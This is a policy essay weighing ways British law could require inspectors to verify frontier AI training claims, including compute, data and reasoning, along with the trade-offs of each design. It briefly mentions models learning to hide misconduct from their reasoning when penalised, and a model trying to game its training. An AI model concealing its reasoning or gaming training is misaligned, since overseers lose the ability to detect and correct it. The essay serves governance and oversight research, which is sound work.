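A law can require some AI verification now, because developers can already keep records and let inspectors in. Checks that nobody can yet carry out are harder to legislate for, because every solution puts the burden of delay on somebody.

Suppose Britain required any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to let an independent Inspectorate verify three claims about the training run:

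- how much computing it used
- that the model learned only from the data the company declared
- that the company never rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning

The claim about reasoning matters because penalizing a model's reasoning can teach the model to stop mentioning its misconduct, as it did in Google's accidental experiment.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing and the origin of training data among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model still needs research. A cruder method is to repeat random stretches of the training run, much as Shavit proposed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a version in which each stretch lies between two consecutive snapshots the company saved during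 training.

If a run has 1,000 such stretches and the company falsified 20 of them, inspectors who repeat 100 have an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If it falsified only one, the chance is 10%. The repeats use about a tenth as much computing as the original run, which could cost tens of millions of pounds.

A dishonest company could hand over "training" code that overwrites the model with numbers worked out in advance, so inspectors would have to read the code as well as run it. Shuffling the order of the data makes some other tricks harder, but it doesn't work when a model generates its own data during training, as in much reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A company would also reward or penalise reasoning during reinforcement learning, so the claim about reasoning is probably the hardest to check.

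### The duty on the British pattern

A draft modelled on section 121 would say that the Inspectorate "may" give a developer a notice if it considers this necessary and proportionate. The notice would require the developer either to use accredited verification technology or to use its best endeavours to develop some. A minister would publish the standards for accreditation, and an outside expert would report on each company before the Inspectorate acted. Ministers would assure Parliament that the Inspectorate would demand only what was technically feasible.

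This draft would never punish a company for failing to do the impossible, but it could stall in several places. The British government took 34 months to publish its accuracy standards, and PUBLIC's estimates imply another 10 to 23 months before the first scanner is accredited. On the same timetable, an AI law would produce its first accredited tool after 44 to 57 months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses 18 months as an example of how long AI might take to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. That figure is a guess, but a law this slow would be badly late even if the true figure were twice as long.

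Accreditation could also stall because inventors need a developer's snapshots and code to show that their method works. If no developer cooperated, the Inspectorate would have no method to accredit and could never issue a notice requiring one. A training run may also last only a few months, so a company could finish one while still contesting the notice. The notice would therefore have to cover future runs.

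Section 125(10) of the *Online Safety Act 2023* limits a notice to how a company designs and runs its service in Britain, or how the service affects people who use it there. A training run in Texas fits neither description well, so an AI law that copied this limit would have to make verification a condition of selling the model in Britain.

### Adding a long-stop date

Parliament could add that the duty applies to every developer above the threshold from 1 January 2029, whether or not the Inspectorate has accredited anything. Developers then couldn't postpone the duty by refusing to help inventors. But if nobody could verify the claim about reasoning by then, honest companies would be in breach through no fault of their own.

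The EU's experience with its high-risk AI rules favours a fixed date over one that depends on readiness. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* says businesses faced a "moving target" under the Commission's rejected plan to link the rules to standards, because the Commission could also have brought the start date forward. Caroli's *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* adds that the rules never legally needed the missing standards, since companies could show compliance in other ways. The rules did need national enforcement bodies, which were also late. A British long-stop date should therefore come with an earlier deadline for the government to set up and staff the Inspectorate.

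Companies would still need guidance in the meantime. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a "standards-free zone" under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, because some technical standards are due only about six weeks before the Act fully applies. Until then, companies can follow drafts, but the drafts give them no legal protection. The UK Parliament could provide that protection by treating a company that followed the latest published draft as compliant until the final version appeared.

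The most serious objection to setting a date is that Parliament might keep moving it. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that postponement only gave Brussels more time. After a second postponement, a sensible company would plan for a third, and people would lose respect for the rule, as Fuller feared. Parliament can't bind its successors, but it can make postponement less tempting by giving each claim its own date. If the claim about reasoning proved too hard to check, Parliament could delay that part while inspectors continued to check the computing and the data.

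### Making the company ask for a waiver

Parliament could instead keep the date and let a developer apply for a twelve-month waiver for one claim. The developer would have to publish what it had tried, why that failed and what it would do instead, and its competitors and outside researchers could reply before the Inspectorate decided. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most, much as the Clean Air Act did with American carmakers.

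But a free waiver would put whichever company had tried hardest at a disadvantage, as the American court feared would happen to Ford. If that company had spent £30 million on verification, the government could remove most of the disadvantage by charging its competitor about the same for a waiver, and could spend the fee on developing the missing method.

The EU's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, loosely resemble such a waiver. However, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that they don't offer the direct route to compliance that standards do. The AI Futures Project's proposal that developers publish some of their safety research is a closer model. Under it, researchers could ask auditors, case by case, for permission to withhold sensitive details.

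The regulator needs to publish its waiver decisions, with trade secrets removed. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know how the US government planned to vet new models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy about this. Secret waivers would be worse, because a newcomer couldn't learn which excuses the regulator had accepted from larger competitors.

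Publication only partly addresses the worry that such a law would entrench large firms. The threshold helps more, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that only five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems. The cost of repeating a tenth of a run also scales with the run's size. But lawyers and secure inspection rooms cost about the same however large the run is, so a company crossing the threshold for the first time would still find the duty relatively expensive.

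### Dated steps

A development duty could replace "best endeavours" with steps whose results other people can see. For the three claims, it might require a developer to:

- give the Inspectorate fingerprints of its snapshots and data within three months
- let inspectors repeat parts of a small training run within nine months
- let them do the same for its largest run within 18 months
- let outsiders try to slip a falsified run past the inspectors within two years

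The UK's development notices also list steps and deadlines, but this duty would apply to every large developer. It would be more specific than Australia's compulsory development programmes, which set no technical targets.

A reluctant company could still do each step badly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how companies exploit gaps in the EU's AI Act, including the freedom to grade some of their own systems, and suggests independent assessment as a partial remedy. Outsiders should therefore choose the falsified run. A company that disliked the duty would still want the inspectors to miss the falsification, so the law shouldn't let one failed test postpone anything.

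The AI Futures Project proposes a duty that could be enforced without requiring anyone to judge whether a company is really trying. Developers would have to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety research, starting at perhaps 5% and rising to 25%, and publish the code and results. A company could use that share to make its models more capable, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would benefit too. The drawback is that companies wouldn't want to use their best secret methods in research they had to publish, so the safety work might be less relevant to their real models.

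### A judge with access

Without access to the model, the code and the training records, an independent judge of feasibility would have to rely on the company's own account. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that Amodei has called for evaluators embedded in the leading companies. The AI Futures Project wants several assessors with the same access as employees, and would average their estimates of risk.

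Such a judge could test a claim that verification was impossible by attempting the verification. But the project warns that companies will pressure the assessors, and that a government could abuse a subjective test to punish a company it disliked. A judge who decides only whether inspectors can repeat part of the training has less room for favouritism than one who estimates the chance of a catastrophe.

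The draft must also specify what happens if the evaluator is late. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would let a developer release its model if the evaluator missed its deadline. The public would then bear the risk if the evaluator were understaffed. If the developer had to wait instead, the delay would harm the developer, and officials would have little reason to hurry.

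### Rules for the meantime

Interim measures can begin immediately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs and later submit risk assessments.

Keeping records may be the best interim measure, because inspectors could later examine them with methods that don't exist yet. A snapshot of a model with a trillion parameters, including what a company needs to resume training, might take 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing a thousand snapshots (14,000 terabytes) would cost $280,000 a month, which is little compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

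The company could keep the encrypted snapshots and give the Inspectorate only a short fingerprint of each. If the company later altered a snapshot, the fingerprint would no longer match. Records would also help after an accident. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that verifiable records of a data centre's activity could help confirm what happened when a model tried to game its training.

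The records can't prevent harm by themselves, though, and stored snapshots are another target for thieves. Ministers might also be satisfied with the interim rules and lose interest in the rest. A stronger interim measure is the AI Futures Project's temporary pause, under which companies would use all their computing to serve customers. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily, but the pause would be far more expensive.

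### Paying outside inventors

Very few people are working on the missing technology. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification aimed at international coordination, and that about 15 engineers work on it full-time. The author runs a company in the field and declares an interest, but even figures five times higher would be tiny for this industry. The post proposes government grants and a verification team at Britain's AI Security Institute, which could test methods by trying to disguise training as ordinary use.

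American proposals are similar. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes setting up a verification project in a US national laboratory and giving Nvidia a contract to help. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* seeks outside inventors.

Grants cost money whether or not the work succeeds. Under an advance purchase commitment, the government would promise to buy a product only if it passes a published test. Suppose a verification device would cost £20 million to develop and has a one in four chance of working. The government promises to buy 100 devices at £2 million each, and each costs £1 million to make. Success would earn the inventor £100 million before development costs, so the attempt is worth £25 million on average, which is enough to justify spending £20 million. If the inventor had to rely on the new duty to create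 the same demand, and thought it had only an even chance of taking effect, the attempt would be worth £12.5 million, which is too little to justify the spending.

Donors used this method for pneumococcal vaccines, pledging $1.5 billion in 2007, but those vaccines were already well advanced, so the example provides little evidence about more distant inventions. A prize may suit an early idea better, because the winner has to demonstrate it only once. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course of about 140 miles, and the best entry travelled less than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year.

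Ordinary government purchasing could also help. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that procurement standards shape what companies develop, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes them as a possible middle ground between a mandate and inaction. A government could refuse to buy models whose training nobody had verified. But money alone would not give inventors access to closed models, so the law would still have to make developers cooperate.

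### A ban above a threshold

The strictest version would prohibit a company from starting a run above some level of risk until the Inspectorate could verify all three claims. Developers would then have a strong reason to help the Inspectorate develop ways to verify them. But the ban would also delay their customers, and a foreign competitor might go ahead in the meantime.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows why a government that promises both low risk and a short delay might not be able to keep both promises. In the paper's example, the last model's risk is about 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. If a company devotes all its computing to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, for a total of about 17. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were half as productive as assumed,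 the halvings would take 34 months, and the government would have to break one promise. The numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, which is a good reason for a statute to specify in advance which promise takes priority.

A ban also works much better if it covers everyone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that race through the dangerous period in 18 months but would take 69 months under a common rule. When only one company slows down, its competitors slow down only partly. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification might even speed up the end of the race, because a developer that can see its rival is about to win may release an unsafe system first.

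A ban is also the worst kind of law in which to specify a safeguard too early. If companies began training models continuously, there might be no separate "run" to verify. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) would allow technology-specific rules only where technology-neutral ones are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe and plausible, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Parliament could put the three claims in the Act and the methods in a list that expires every two years, though the claims could still become outdated.

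### The case for no mandate

Opponents of such a duty can argue that the Inspectorate would spend years checking claims that turn out not to matter. *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while governments build the ability to regulate well. Companies also have commercial reasons to prove their claims. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* compares today's AI market to the used-car market before odometers, and finds demand for verification among developers, data centres and customers.

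A weak mandate could do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which a weak standard can make the final product less safe if it applies only to companies adapting a general-purpose AI system.

The alternative is to rely on disclosure, liability and publicly funded research. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that developers publish test results from before and after they add safeguards, which would show how much the safeguards achieve. This would require a law, or at least a strong norm, but no new technology. Under liability, courts would make companies pay for the harm they caused. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that governments treat verification as a public good alongside liability.

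This is a strong case against ordering companies to prove the claim about reasoning today, but a weaker one for relying on liability alone. A company worth £1 trillion that caused £10 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so liability would deter it too little. Insurance could help, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that meaningful cover for catastrophic AI risks won't be available by default, and favours making insurance compulsory. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds that catastrophe bonds and similar private schemes can't work without safety certification that outsiders can audit. Liability would therefore need some of the same missing technology.

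The United States is already trying a voluntary approach. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, although its audits could reduce risk.

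The designs differ in who loses most if verification technology arrives late:

| Design | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|
| British-style power | The public, which goes without verification |
| Long-stop date | Developers, or the public if Parliament moves the date |
| Public waiver | The public, though the applicant pays a fee |
| Dated steps | Developers pay for the work; the public bears the remaining risk |
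| Independent judge | The developer if it must wait for a decision; the public if it need not |
| Interim records | Developers pay a little; the public bears most of the risk |
| Grants | Taxpayers, and the public while it waits |
| Purchase commitment or prize | Inventors who fail, and the public while it waits |
| Prohibition until ready | Developers and their customers |
| No mandate | The public, except for damages that developers can pay |
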